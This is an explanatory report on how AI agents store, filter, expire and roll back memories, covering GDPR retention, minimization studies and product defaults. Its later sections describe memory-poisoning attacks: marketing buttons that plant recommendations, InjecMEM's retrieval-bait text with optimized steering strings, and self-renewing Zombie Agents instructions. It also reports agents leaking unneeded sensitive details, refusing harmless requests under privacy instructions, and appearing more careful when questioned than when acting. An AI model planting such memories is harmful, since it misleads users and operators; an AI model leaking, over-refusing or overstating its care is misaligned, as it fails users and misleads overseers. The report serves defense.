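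Microsoft says that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, records each update to its memory in the organization's audit log, where security staff can search for it alongside other alerts. The memories themselves follow the same retention and search rules as email. Microsoft aims to trace a memory from its source document to the answers it later influenced. References can support much of this tracing without copying any text, but a reference to a document can't be followed once the document is gone.

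Monitoring an agent for privacy violations can create the same problem. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) describes a monitor that checks each of an agent's messages and tool calls against four GDPR rules. One rule is that after a person requests erasure, the agent may not disclose that person again. No attack succeeded when the data was labeled perfectly. When the researchers deliberately introduced errors into 10% of the labels, up to 12% of attacks succeeded, and the monitor raised false alarms in up to 16% of cases.

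The monitor stops disclosures but doesn't delete anything, and it keeps an audit record of every event, including those it blocks. If the agent tries to repeat an erased home address, the monitor prevents the user from seeing it, but the address would remain in the audit record if the record included the full message. Recording only the rule, the time and the type of data would avoid this.

Investigators do sometimes need the text, for instance to see how the wording of the false claim about a software update changed over time. A company can handle this with several stores, each with its own readers and period:

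| Store | Contents | Who can open it | Example period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live memory | Text the agent uses | The agent and permitted users | Set by the purpose of each entry |
| Event log | References, times and actions, without text | Security staff | 12 months |
| Recent versions | Encrypted text of changed or deleted entries | Two named investigators | 30 days |
| Legal hold | Copies of specific entries | Legal department | Until the hold ends |

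The event log needs a limit too, because it shows what individual employees did and when. The 30-day limit for recent versions is a compromise, and an intruder who stayed as long as Blackbaud's did would still be there after it expired. The GDPR allows a company to keep old versions of server maps longer than old versions of personal notes, but the maps are what an intruder most wants. Access matters more here than the retention period. The agent should not be able to reach the last three stores, because a hostile web page could get it to search them.

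A legal hold is an instruction to stop deleting records that may be needed in a dispute or investigation. The written record of a hold should list the case, the entries it covers, the person who approved it and the date of the next review. Copying those entries to the restricted store lets normal deletion continue in the live memory, so the agent stops using an erased fact even while the lawyers keep a copy. When the hold ends, any entry whose original retention period has expired should be deleted the same day.

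## How little can an agent store and still do its work?

Deciding whether to store something at all, a control called admission, can save a company a lot of later work because a record that an agent never writes needs no time limit, archive or legal hold. The risk is that the agent will later need something it didn't store. The GDPR requires data minimization but gives no method for working out how much data a purpose needs, so researchers have tried to measure it.

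### An early test on film ratings

In *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020) turned data minimization into a test for recommender systems, which use people's past ratings to suggest films or places. The test is to find the smallest number of ratings per user that keeps the loss of quality below a chosen threshold. The threshold applies to the average loss across all users in "global" minimization and to each user's own loss in "per-user" minimization.

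One study tested how well software could predict film ratings from limited data, using about 2,500 users of the film site MovieLens who had each rated at least 45 films. The software received between one and 100 of a user's ratings and had to predict others. With one standard method, the typical error was 0.82 stars when the software received all the available ratings, 0.83 with 15 chosen at random, and 0.88 with only one. The 15-rating limit withheld 79% of a user's data on average, and the one-rating limit withheld 99%.

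Those averages look excellent, but some users got much worse recommendations, so a system can pass the global test and still fail the per-user one.

Film ratings are also easy to predict. Most people's ratings are close together, so a guess near the average is rarely far off. The software had also learned from the complete ratings of the other 70% of users. *What Data is Really Necessary?* (2025) distinguishes minimizing the data used to make a recommendation from minimizing the data used to build the model, and this experiment did only the first. An IT agent can't use thousands of similar networks in the same way to fill gaps in its knowledge of one company's network.

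The choice of ratings mattered as well as the number. When the software had ratings only for a user's favorite films, its error rose from 0.89 stars with one rating to 1.00 with 15.

### What a model needs to answer a prompt

In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) asked a similar question about language models. For each personal detail in a prompt, their software could keep it, generalize it ("New York" becomes "a city in the U.S.") or replace it with a bare label. It started with the most heavily censored version and revealed a little more at a time until the model's answer was good enough. They ran this search with nine models on 533 prompts, including real chats and multiple-choice questions on medicine and law.

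GPT-5 could do without 85.7% of the details in the chats and needed only a general version of another 8.6%. Qwen2.5-0.5B, which is small enough to run on a user's own device, needed 69.7% of the details unchanged. This complicates privacy protection, because the models that need the least personal data mostly run on someone else's servers.

On the chats, the software put the original details back into the model's answer before judging it, so GPT-5's result doesn't mean that 85.7% of the details were useless. A model can write a good letter without seeing the recipient's name, but the finished letter still needs the name. For an agent's memory, this supports hiding many details from the model, but not necessarily destroying them.

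The researchers also asked the models to decide which details a prompt needed without using the search. The models mostly kept too much, often generalizing a detail they could have removed. An agent that decides for itself what to remember may also keep too much. It can't easily use the search instead, because the search needs a specific task and a way to check the answer, and an agent usually doesn't know the later task when it writes a memory.

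### Agents that reveal more than the task needs

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents use only the data a task requires. It gave agents 246 tasks on working copies of Reddit, an online shop and GitLab, a site where programmers share and review code. Each task came with a chat, email thread or note that contained both the information the agent needed and sensitive information it didn't need. In one example, an agent had to approve a colleague's code after reading a conversation that also mentioned someone's upcoming absence. The agent approved the code and mentioned the absence in its comment.

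| Model | Tasks with a leak | With privacy instructions | Tasks completed | With privacy instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.2% | 8.5% | 45.5% | 41.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.9% | 17.9% | 34.1% | 32.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.8% | 6.1% | 40.2% | 38.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.8% | 6.5% | 35.0% | 30.9% |

The instructions told the agent which kinds of information were sensitive and showed it worked examples. They cut leaks substantially, but agents completed slightly fewer tasks, mostly because they sometimes refused harmless requests. All of these models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents.

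The improvement was also uneven. Among the 96 tasks that involved writing a Reddit post, the number in which at least one model leaked something fell from 89 to 18 after the instructions were added. Among the 48 GitLab tasks, which are closest to an IT agent's work, it fell only from 29 to 24.

The researchers also had GPT-4o remove unnecessary data before the agent started, which is similar to filtering data as it is written to memory. They found the results unsatisfactory. This is a reason not to rely on a general request to "minimize" the data, though a filter with precise rules might do better.

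*AgentDAM* concludes that asking a model whether it should share something makes it look more careful than it is. The evidence is weaker than the paper suggests, because the figures it uses for the agents' privacy match the task completion scores in its main results. With the privacy scores from those results, GPT-4o still does better when questioned (92%) than when acting (64%), but Llama 3.3 does slightly worse (82% against 88%). An operator should still test what an agent does, because its answers about privacy can mislead in either direction.

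### What products store by default

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes ChatGPT's memories of real users. Eighty people used their GDPR right of access to get their data from OpenAI and donated it to research. The data from 65 of them contained 2,050 memory entries in total.

Users had explicitly asked for only 4% of the entries, and ChatGPT had created the rest on its own. The researchers identified requests by searching users' messages for words such as "remember", "save" and "store". This search would have missed a request like "from now on, answer in French", so the true share may be somewhat higher. ChatGPT was still selective, writing about one memory for every eleven messages in the conversations that produced any.

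According to the study, 28% of the entries contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 7% contained data in the law's specially protected categories, such as health. GPT-4o labeled the entries, and in a sample of 100 it agreed with the human reviewers only 74% of the time on average. The 28% also seems low as a legal estimate, because a note about a known account holder's preferences would normally count as personal data even without a name.

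OpenAI's documentation at the time said that ChatGPT was trained not to remember sensitive information proactively, yet 35% of participants had health information in their ChatGPT memories. *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI has more recently acknowledged that sensitive information may appear in memory. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) found that commercial agents tested in June and July 2026 also stored health and other sensitive details.

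In August 2026, Anthropic introduced a stricter default under which Claude does not store topics such as health, religion, politics or ethnicity unless the user opts in, according to its post *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. The same update made it easier for other information to enter memory. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* reports that the update removed the pause at the end of a conversation, when a user might have decided that the exchange wasn't worth keeping.

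Anthropic's help page lists project details, ongoing work and technical preferences among the things Claude remembers. With these defaults, Claude would probably leave out an engineer's medical appointment but might well keep a description of the billing servers.

### Five steps for one sentence

A filter can do more than accept or reject a memory. Suppose an engineer tells the invented IT agent: "Maria has a hospital appointment on Sunday, so if the backup on server bkp-02 fails, restart it with token K7XQ." The software first has to classify the parts of this sentence. It can then handle them in four ways:

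| Method | What enters memory | What a thief could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Nothing | Nothing |
| Use placeholders | PERSON-1 has HEALTH-EVENT-1 on Sunday, so if the backup on SERVER-1 fails, restart it with TOKEN-1 | Someone is away on Sunday, and a token can restart the backup |
| Generalize | An engineer is away on Sunday, so someone else may have to restart a failed backup | Backups may get less attention on Sunday |
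| Store pointers | If a backup fails, check the on-call calendar and the restart guide, and get the token from the vault | Where the company keeps the guide and the token |

*MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts information into four levels. The lowest covers general preferences and habits. The second covers details that identify a person, such as Maria's name, and the third covers details that could cause serious harm, such as the hospital appointment. The highest covers anything a thief could use immediately, including passwords, tokens, connection strings and exploitable details of internal access.

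Their best detection model scored 86% on their own test of detailed, privacy-heavy conversations, and GPT-5.2 scored 69%. The score accounts for both missed details and false alarms, and gives partial credit for near misses. Even 86% is too low to rely on the model alone to catch tokens, because missing one can be enough to cause harm. Many tokens have a recognizable format, so a simple pattern check should run alongside the model.

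If the software rejects the whole sentence, no part of it can leak from memory, but the agent also won't remember how to restart the backup. Cutting out only the sensitive parts can also do a lot of damage. Chen and colleagues replaced every private detail with asterisks in conversations stored by mem0, one of the three memory systems they tested. Its accuracy on questions about those conversations dropped from 68.6% to 26.8%. Part of this drop was inevitable because some of the questions depended on the missing details.

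Chen and colleagues got much better results by replacing each detail with a placeholder that shows its type. A table on the user's device records what each placeholder stands for. The cloud service stores and processes only the placeholders, and the device puts the real values back into the answer. With this method, mem0's accuracy was 67.9%, and no system they tested lost more than 1.6 percentage points. With numbered placeholders that didn't show the type, mem0's accuracy was 63.9%.

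The method depends heavily on the detector. When GPT-5.2 chose what to replace, mem0's accuracy was only 32.2%.

Placeholders would protect a company if someone broke into the cloud database, as CodeWall did with McKinsey's Lilli. They would help much less against an infostealer on the user's computer, because the table with the real values is there too, and it gathers the sensitive data into a short, organized list. A placeholder also stops hiding a value once the software restores that value in a message to an outside tool.

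Generalizing a sentence to make it vaguer requires no table, so an attacker can't recover the original just by stealing another file. However, readers can sometimes guess the missing details. When AI models attacked prompts that Zhou and colleagues had minimized, they correctly guessed 5.6% to 14.9% of generalized details, depending on the source of the prompts, compared with 2.7% to 7.7% of removed ones. For the backup, the general version also omits which server to restart.

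Generalizing can also happen before information reaches the agent. Dash and colleagues trained models to rewrite users' questions so that they would not reveal anything about the person asking. "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" could become a question about strategies for quitting. More than 94% of the rewritten questions did not link the sensitive information to the user.

An agent can store a pointer, which gives the location of information, instead of the information itself. When the agent needs the token, it requests it from the vault, which can check whether the agent still has permission and log the request. If the company replaces the token, the pointer still works, but a stored copy would not. Maria's absence stays in the calendar, so the company can correct or delete it in one place.

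An agent that stores pointers instead of the information itself depends on other systems when it needs that information. During a large outage, when an IT agent has the most to do, the vault or calendar may be down too. A company could keep an emergency copy of the restart guide outside the agent's memory. Pointers also need tight permissions, because an intruder who takes over the agent may be able to follow them.

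### What users want kept out

Security staff can recognize a dangerous token, but they can't easily tell which ordinary remarks a person will regret. Xu and colleagues asked 146 users about times when they had told an AI something and later wanted it forgotten. They developed 15 categories from 179 such incidents. Some are familiar, such as health, money and legal proceedings, but others rarely appear in privacy rules, including negative self-image, conflicts with colleagues or friends, and emotional vulnerability.

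What users wanted remembered often depended on context. In one example, a user is happy for an AI to remember that they work in tech, but not that they are looking for another job while still employed. A rule covering all "employment information" would either keep both facts or remove both.

The researchers mainly argue that a conversation can require information that isn't worth keeping afterwards. They built a filter called FENCE to apply this idea. Users choose which categories to protect, and all 15 start switched on. When a message falls into a protected category, the AI can still use it to answer, but FENCE keeps the conversation out of long-term memory and, by default, deletes it after 24 hours. The user can override either decision.

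FENCE blocks whole conversations, which some users found too broad. One pointed out that a long-running chat can contain months of unrelated material. For an IT agent, a single remark about a hospital appointment could block the record of an entire outage, so filtering individual sentences would work better.

The filter will also make mistakes. In a test with 1,300 messages, the small model that FENCE uses found 82% of the category labels that human reviewers had assigned, and about a third of the labels it applied were wrong. Gemini 3.8 Flash found 94%, and a similar share of its labels were wrong. The researchers think a wrongly applied label is better than a missed one, because a user can add information back but can't easily undo unwanted storage.

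Fifteen people tried FENCE and an ordinary memory system in sessions of about an hour. Twelve found FENCE's memory easier to understand, and most trusted it more, but it did not clearly reduce mental effort. The researchers conclude that the extra protection did not make the system less useful to participants. That is true of the sessions, but an hour with an invented scenario is too short for anyone to miss a memory that the filter blocked. Users would notice the loss weeks later, when they have to explain something again.

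### Nobody knows in advance what will be useful

The main difficulty with admission is that the agent has to decide what to store before it knows what it will need. When the certificate failure first occurs, the fix looks like a one-off. It becomes obvious that the agent should have saved it only after the third or fourth failure. A strict filter would be most likely to reject such a fix when the agent has the best record of it.

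The agent can look up much of this information again instead of storing it. The company already has an on-call calendar, a server inventory and a vault, which are usually more up to date than the agent's notes. If the agent doesn't store a copy of the calendar and later needs it, looking it up takes a few seconds, but if someone steals a stored copy, the company can't undo the leak.

This reply is weaker for information that exists nowhere else. There may be no written record of why a fix worked, which other fixes failed, or what an engineer said about an odd setting, and the system logs that could explain the failure may have expired. The argument for preferring false alarms then partly fails, because a wrong rejection can be permanent too. An IT agent can't observe last month's outage again, whereas a user can remind an assistant about a gluten allergy.

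Before saving something, the agent should consider whether it could get the information again, how long that would take, whether the source would be available in an emergency, and what a thief could do with the information. It shouldn't save the token, because the vault already has it and a thief could use it at once. The lesson from an unusual outage is worth saving, ideally without the names and secrets in the conversation.

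An agent may not benefit from everything it stores. Lin and colleagues distinguish between the useful information in an agent's history, the part of it that memory retains, and the part the agent uses. The memory-dependent tasks they recommend therefore test a strict filter better than a count of saved facts does.

### From personal data to server maps

These experiments mostly concern information about people, but some of the results should also apply to environment knowledge. An access token is dangerous in any kind of store, and both *MemPrivacy* and *AgentDAM* include credentials among their sensitive data. Placeholders should also work for server names when the model only needs to know that two incidents involved the same machine.

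Other results probably won't carry over as well. A patient's name rarely affects the answer to a medical exam question, which is one reason models could do without so much personal data. In an IT fault, the exact server, software version and connection may be the answer, so an operator can probably remove much less than 85.7% of such details.

The per-user problem from the film ratings has a close parallel in IT agents. An agent with a small memory might do well on average because most of its tasks are routine, yet fail during a rare outage, when the company needs it most. The company should set a separate minimum score for those rare tasks.

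Filters that look for sensitive words can also miss dangerous environment knowledge. The note that nobody monitors the backups at weekends contains no name, number or password to replace, because the danger is in the meaning of the whole sentence. The top level in *MemPrivacy* could cover such a note as an exploitable detail, but a high overall detection score doesn't show that the model would recognize it.

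Pointers should suit environment knowledge better than personal preferences, because a company usually has an official record of its servers, while the user may be the only source for their taste in airlines. But replacing the backup note with a pointer wouldn't remove the danger, because anyone who followed the pointer would learn the same thing. The company would do better to have someone check the backups at weekends.

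## How do expiry rules work, and do they remove planted memories?

Any filter will miss some entries that an agent should never have stored, and many harmless entries stop being useful after a few weeks. Expiry rules delete both kinds automatically. Products and research systems mostly use the five rules below, alone or in combination.

| Rule | The software deletes an entry when | Likely effect on the invented IT agent |
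|---|---|---|
| Fixed age | It reaches a set age | The certificate fix goes, even if the failure is about to recur |
| Time since last use | The agent hasn't used it for a set period | The certificate fix stays, but the procedure for a once-a-year outage goes |
| Count limit | The store is full and the entry is the oldest | A month full of alarms pushes out notes from quieter months |
| Decaying score | Its score, which falls over time, drops below a cut-off | Passing details go within days, lasting ones within months |
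| Importance and sensitivity | The store is full and the entry has the lowest value, after a penalty for sensitivity | The medical appointment goes early, if the software recognizes it as sensitive |

A count limit doesn't set a fixed lifetime. If an agent may keep 2,000 entries and writes five a day, each one lasts 400 days, but at 50 a day each lasts 40. Anyone who can get the agent to write many entries can push out the genuine ones.

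A decaying score often follows the formula e^(−λt), where t is the time since the memory was last used and λ sets how fast the score falls. *FSFM* (Gu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a selective forgetting system tested on data from China Mobile's customer service assistant. It sets λ to 0.05 for lasting business knowledge and 0.2 for passing context. If t is in days and the cut-off score is 0.05, unused business knowledge would last about 60 days and unused passing context about 15.

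Alqithami (2025), in *Forgetful but Faithful*, gives an explicit formula for weighing importance against sensitivity. The paper's memory system, MaRS, ranks each entry by

score = (U − p·s) / w

where U is the entry's estimated usefulness, s is its sensitivity from 0 to 1, p is the weight the operator gives to privacy, and w is the entry's length in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The estimate of usefulness draws on how recently and how often the agent used the entry, how well it connects to other entries, and how closely it matches the current goal.

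With p at 0.5, a 50-token entry about the engineer's medical appointment, with a usefulness of 0.3 and a sensitivity of 0.9, scores −0.003. A note of the same length that nobody monitors the backups at weekends scores 0.007, with a usefulness of 0.4 and a sensitivity of only 0.1 because it contains no names or secrets. The software deletes the appointment first, which suits data protection law, but the backup note is more useful to an intruder.

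Like a count limit, MaRS deletes entries only when the store exceeds its budget, so a store with plenty of room could keep everything for years. A company that has to justify how long it holds personal data therefore also needs an age limit.

### How much a time limit leaves in the store

Under a fixed age limit, the size of the store settles at a level that is easy to work out:

entries held = entries added per day × days kept

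An agent that saves five sensitive entries a day holds 150 of them under a 30-day limit and 1,825 under a one-year limit. The store reaches this level after it has run for the length of the limit, and from then on each day's deletions match the additions. (Queueing theorists call this Little's law. It also works when lifetimes vary, using the average.)

A thief who copies the store once gets about twelve times as many sensitive entries under the one-year limit as under the 30-day limit. The ratio is smaller for an intruder who keeps access, because they also get everything the agent writes during that time. The total is the number of sensitive entries written per day times the sum of the retention limit in days and the days of access. Blackbaud's intruder had access for 103 days. Over that period, the same agent would expose 665 sensitive entries under the 30-day limit and 2,340 under the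 one-year limit, about 3.5 times as many.

Writing fewer sensitive entries helps in both situations. If a filter stopped four of the five sensitive entries each day, a 103-day visit under the 30-day limit would expose 133 entries instead of 665.

### When use resets the clock

If each use of an entry restarts its time limit, the formula no longer gives a fixed maximum. For example, under a rule that deletes entries after 30 days without use, an entry that the agent retrieves for a report every two weeks never expires.

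Irregular use can have nearly the same effect. Suppose the agent has a one-in-seven chance of retrieving an entry each day, and the software deletes the entry only after 30 consecutive days without use. If *s* is the chance of a day without use and *n* is the limit in days, the entry lasts an average of (1 − *s*ⁿ) / ((1 − *s*)*s*ⁿ) days. In this example, the average is about 707 days, or nearly two years. With a one-in-five chance of use each day, it is about eleven years.

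An entry can be retrieved without being useful. Search software returns the closest matches it has, so an outdated note on a popular subject can keep appearing in results, and each appearance may restart its expiry timer even if the agent ignores the note.

The store keeps growing if even a small share of entries never expires. If the agent saves five sensitive entries a day and regular use preserves one in ten of them indefinitely, a 30-day limit on the rest leaves about 320 sensitive entries after one year and 680 after three.

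A second time limit that use can't extend solves this problem. An operator might delete an entry after 30 days without use, and after 180 days even if it is still being used, unless a person approves keeping it. For personal data, the retention period should start when the data's purpose ends, so later questions about the rota wouldn't prolong storage of the note about the engineer's shift swap.

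Some products renew entries less obviously. OpenSearch is open-source search software that can also store agent memory. According to OpenSearch's *Agentic memory retention*, adding a message to a session updates the whole session's date, and the software deletes the messages only when it deletes the session. If an IT agent handled every alarm in one continuous session, the first message would last as long as the session stayed active, even under a 90-day limit.

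### Settings in current products

Two expiry rules with the same time limit can keep memories for different lengths of time. When GitHub (2026) announced memory for Copilot, its coding assistant, in January, it said that memories automatically expired after 28 days. GitHub's documentation, *Copilot Memory*, now says that the software deletes entries that go unused for 28 days, and that the timer may reset whenever Copilot successfully validates and uses an entry. A frequently used entry may therefore now last indefinitely.

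In *Agentic Memory*, Salesforce applies different default rules to different types of memory. A user's preferences, such as writing style, lose relevance over time unless later conversations reinforce them. Facts about the user, such as their role, relationships, deadlines and technical environment, persist indefinitely.

Amazon's AgentCore, a set of services for running agents, requires developers to choose a time limit for stored data, which can be from one to 365 days according to AWS's *Memory*. AWS's *Create an AgentCore Memory* says the limit applies to raw events in short-term memory, such as the messages in a conversation. If a developer turns on long-term memory, the service also extracts information from those events and saves it as separate records, according to AWS's *Memory types*. A one-day limit on conversations therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent forgets what it learned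 from them.

| Product | What expires | What can stay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSearch | Nothing by default | Everything, until an operator turns retention on and sets limits |
| Salesforce | Preferences, gradually | Conversation summaries and facts about the user, until someone deletes them |
| GitHub Copilot | Entries unused for 28 days | Entries that Copilot keeps validating and using |
| AWS AgentCore | Raw events, after 1 to 365 days | Extracted long-term records, which the limit on raw events doesn't cover |

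Consumer assistants, including ChatGPT, give users more control over which memories are kept. Microsoft says Microsoft 365 Copilot users can view their saved memories in the settings, remove them individually or turn the feature off.

Turning off an agent's memory may not delete what it has already stored. GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026) explains that administrators can disable memory for a code repository, which stops Copilot from storing or reading facts about it but leaves the existing facts in place. If the expiry rule still runs, those facts should disappear within 28 days, since nothing can use them, but GitHub doesn't promise this in the announcement. According to the documentation for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, asking the agent to forget an entry in Copilot's cloud memory only lowers the entry's rating. Users have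 to go to the settings page to delete it permanently.

Operators should also check when the system deletes expired memories. OpenSearch runs its deletion job every 24 hours by default, and until then searches still return expired memories. An operator can set the interval to as long as a week, so a memory with a one-day limit could stay searchable for eight days. The job doesn't run at all in OpenSearch's multi-tenancy mode, where one installation serves several separate customers, even if each customer has a retention policy. OpenSearch labels the whole feature experimental and advises against using it in production.

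Operators can "pin" selected memories to exempt them from OpenSearch's limits. Pinning would protect the procedure for a once-a-year outage, which a last-use rule would otherwise delete. Because pinned memories never expire, someone needs to review them from time to time.

### Does forgetting make an agent work better?

Expiry could help an agent as well as protect its users, because a store full of outdated entries may return the wrong ones. OpenSearch gives this as a reason to set limits, and GitHub says Copilot's 28-day rule prevents stale information from lingering. This is plausible, but two studies that tested deletion rules offer little evidence for it.

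Alqithami compared rules on FiFA, a benchmark built around simulated conversations and tasks. Each run had 15 agents with different personalities, in settings such as social gatherings, group projects and crises. The study tested six deletion policies with five memory sizes, from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, and repeated each combination ten times, for 300 runs in total. The main results cover five of the policies:

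| Policy | Overall score | Goals completed | Privacy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete at random | 0.635 | 7.8% | 0.722 |
| Delete the oldest | 0.602 | 6.1% | 0.752 |
| Delete the least important | 0.601 | 7.1% | 0.737 |
| Delete the least recently used | 0.590 | 5.8% | 0.780 |
| Hybrid of several rules | 0.589 | 6.9% | 0.768 |

According to the paper's abstract, the hybrid policy performed best, with a score of about 0.911, but it ranked last in these results. Random deletion ranked first overall and had the most completed goals. The differences in privacy were too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.485), so the study doesn't show that any of these rules protects privacy better than another.

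Random deletion does well partly because of how the benchmark adds up its scores. Policies earn points for using little computation, and an agent that rarely mentions other people loses almost no points for forgetting them. Since all six policies delete entries, the study also can't show whether deletion works better than keeping everything.

Giving the agents sixteen times as much memory made no significant difference to any of the individual measures. Agents may need very little memory, or the tasks may have been too hard for extra memory to help, since the agents completed fewer than 8% of their goals under every policy in the table.

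Gu and colleagues compared a system that kept every record with one that had room for only 70% of them and deleted the rest. They used two samples of more than 430,000 records each from China Mobile's assistant, one from Guangdong province and one from all 31 provinces in the study. The smaller store handled queries faster, averaging 8.56 seconds in the Guangdong test, compared with 11.12 for the full store.

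It did much less well at choosing which records to keep. In the Guangdong test it retained 70.4% of the important records, 54.1% of the sensitive ones and nearly all of those labeled generic and low-quality. The results for the 31 provinces were similar. Deleting 30% of the records at random would also have kept about 70% of the important ones, although the paper calls its result an intelligent trade-off.

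With the smaller store, the software also removed all 1,000 "dangerous" items the researchers had added. These came from a public collection of harmful content, such as hate speech and violence, and had labels that gave them a large penalty. The result shows that the software deletes what someone has already identified as dangerous, but it is little evidence that the software would delete planted instructions, which may look harmless. The study also didn't measure whether the assistant's answers improved.

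The main argument for expiry is therefore that it reduces what a thief, a court order or a careless answer can expose. It also makes searches faster, but any improvement in the agent's work is still mostly unproven.

### Buttons that plant recommendations

Companies already use memory poisoning for marketing. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were putting "Summarize with AI" buttons on their web pages. Clicking one opened the visitor's AI assistant with a prefilled request for a summary, which also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

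Microsoft's researchers examined links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 distinct requests of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and legal services. All 31 companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free tools for making the buttons advertised them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

These figures count attempts, and Microsoft doesn't say how many succeeded. The effect varied between assistants and over time. Some behaviors previously reported in Microsoft's Copilot no longer worked when tested. Still, the cases show that people other than criminals have a reason to plant memories, and doing so takes very little skill.

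A planted recommendation has no natural end date. A fixed 28-day limit would remove it within 28 days of the click that planted it, though another click could plant it again. A rule based on last use might never remove it, because every question on the subject could reset the expiry date. For example, someone who asks about investments once a week would keep renewing a planted tip about a cryptocurrency site.

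Microsoft recommends that users look through their stored memories, delete any they don't remember creating, and clear the memory periodically. This should work for an obvious advertisement in a short list. It is less practical for an IT agent with thousands of technical notes, where a false one may look like all the others.

### What happens to a planted entry over time

Researchers have reduced the access an attacker needs. In AgentPoison (2024), the attacker could write directly to the agent's memory store. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) described MINJA, an attack that plants records through ordinary requests. In *InjecMEM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) described an attack that needs only one interaction.

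Their planted text has two parts. One covers many common aspects of a subject, such as health, so that later searches on that subject are likely to find it. The other is a short string, produced by an automated search, that pushes the model toward an answer the attacker has chosen. Tian and colleagues tested it on two memory systems:

| Memory system | Searches that found the planted entry | Success once found | Success overall |
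|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryOS | 46.5% | 76.6% | 35.6% |
| MemGPT | 37.2% | 48.6% | 18.1% |

The attack succeeds only if the search finds the planted entry and the model then follows it, so the overall rate is the product of the rates for those two steps. For an operator who wants to know how many answers would go wrong, the relevant figure is the overall rate of 35.6%, because the 76.6% applies only to entries that have already reached the model.

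That figure also depends on how many questions are counted. In MemoryOS, the search found the planted entry for 61.4% of first questions on the subject, but the average over the first 50 questions was 35.4%, because newer memories were competing with it. If the model had followed the retrieved entry equally often throughout, the attack would have succeeded about 27% of the time over those 50 questions. The planted entry was most dangerous at the beginning, before a time limit of several weeks would have taken effect.

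The attacker needs full access to the agent's model, and the researchers tested only small open models. A string made for one Qwen model didn't work at all on smaller and larger versions. Once the search had found a string using two versions, that string succeeded 64.2% of the time on the larger one. An attacker might therefore prepare an attack on small public models and use it on a related model.

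Lin and colleagues warn that deletion rules based on recent or frequent use may keep planted entries while discarding legitimate ones. An entry like the one in *InjecMEM* is designed to turn up in many searches, so a last-use rule could renew it repeatedly. It could also score well under the MaRS formula, which favors frequent use and relevance to the current goal. The privacy penalty wouldn't help, since a false product recommendation contains nothing sensitive.

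Some planted entries can renew themselves. *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested an instruction that an agent saves from a web page. In later tasks, the instruction leads the agent back to the attacker's page, where it saves the instruction again.

The researchers first tested this on a memory that drops its oldest contents when it is full. Ordinary planted instructions disappeared once enough new material had arrived, but the self-renewing one remained after each of the 20 or so later tasks. They also tested a searchable store of 3,000 entries, where the self-renewing attack left about 240 copies and ordinary attacks left about 100. That test favored the attacker, because the agent first went through 300 rounds of tasks designed to bring it to the malicious page.

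A fixed age limit doesn't solve this either, because each new copy has a new date. Blocking the attacker's page should stop this type of renewal if the operator also removes the copies already in memory. Limiting what the agent may save from web pages would also help.

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, how the agent wrote its memories affected the attack's success rate more than the defenses added to the prompt did. The attack succeeded about 77% of the time when the agent saved its history word for word, about 12% when it saved its own reflections, and between 3% and 15% when it saved condensed lessons. Three standard ways of telling the model not to follow outside instructions left the success rate above 60%.

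Yang and colleagues don't consider rewriting a valid defense, since even a 15% success rate can turn a malicious action into a permanent rule. That is a good reason not to rely on rewriting alone, but it still greatly reduces the success rate. Tian and colleagues likewise designed their attack mainly for systems that store the original text. But MemMorph, another attack that Lin and colleagues review, uses memories designed to survive rewriting.

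### Checking where an entry came from

An agent can check a memory before acting on it, however old the memory is. In an example from GitHub (2026), one Copilot agent learns a project's format for log messages, and another verifies that memory before applying the format to new code. GitHub said outdated and incorrect memories were part of its biggest concern when it tested the system.

The check works well for Copilot because the current code shows whether a saved fact is true. Copilot may save a fact from a proposed change that the project later rejects, but GitHub says that fact shouldn't affect Copilot's behavior unless the current code supports it. An IT agent could similarly check its map of the billing servers against the company's official inventory, but it has no such record for checking a note that a certain supplier is trustworthy.

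For such claims, the agent can at least record the source and treat web pages as less reliable than the company's engineers. But it is hard to preserve that record as the agent rewrites its memories. Louck (2026), whose work Lin and colleagues review, studied how a claim can look more authoritative than its source once it appears in a summary or a trusted tool repeats it. Louck's rule ties a claim's authority to its original source and to explicit approvals, so rewording the claim doesn't give it more authority. The rule still depends on the software identifying the source correctly.

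Screening text for suspicious wording is a weaker check. Another study in Lin and colleagues' review found that plain false statements got past the screening it tested. The false claim in the IT agent's memory, that a software update is safe to install without review, contains no strange instructions for such screening to detect.

Unlike expiry, source checks require the agent to consult another system or ask a person before it acts, which can slow it down during an outage. A company could reserve the strictest checks for actions that are hard to reverse, such as installing software or changing permissions.

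### Returning memory to an earlier state

If a false entry still gets through, an operator may want to restore the whole memory to a point before it arrived. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves a snapshot of an agent's memory every time the agent writes to it. A user can ask in ordinary language to undo a change, and the system searches descriptions of the saved versions for the right one. It then restores that version and discards all later ones.

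ChronoMem's weak part is its search, which chose the right version first in 20.5% of cases on one benchmark and 33.4% on another. After a real attack, an operator would do better to find the bad entry's date in a log and select the version by its identifier, which ChronoMem also allows.

Rolling back the memory worked much better than telling the model to ignore what it had learned since. On questions about an earlier point in a long conversation, a small Llama model scored 36.1 out of 100 after a rollback, 19.3 with the full history and an instruction to answer as if the later part hadn't happened, and 2.3 with the instruction alone and no change to its memory. These tests used ordinary conversations, not poisoned memories, so they support removing bad entries but don't show how well rollback repairs the damage from an attack.

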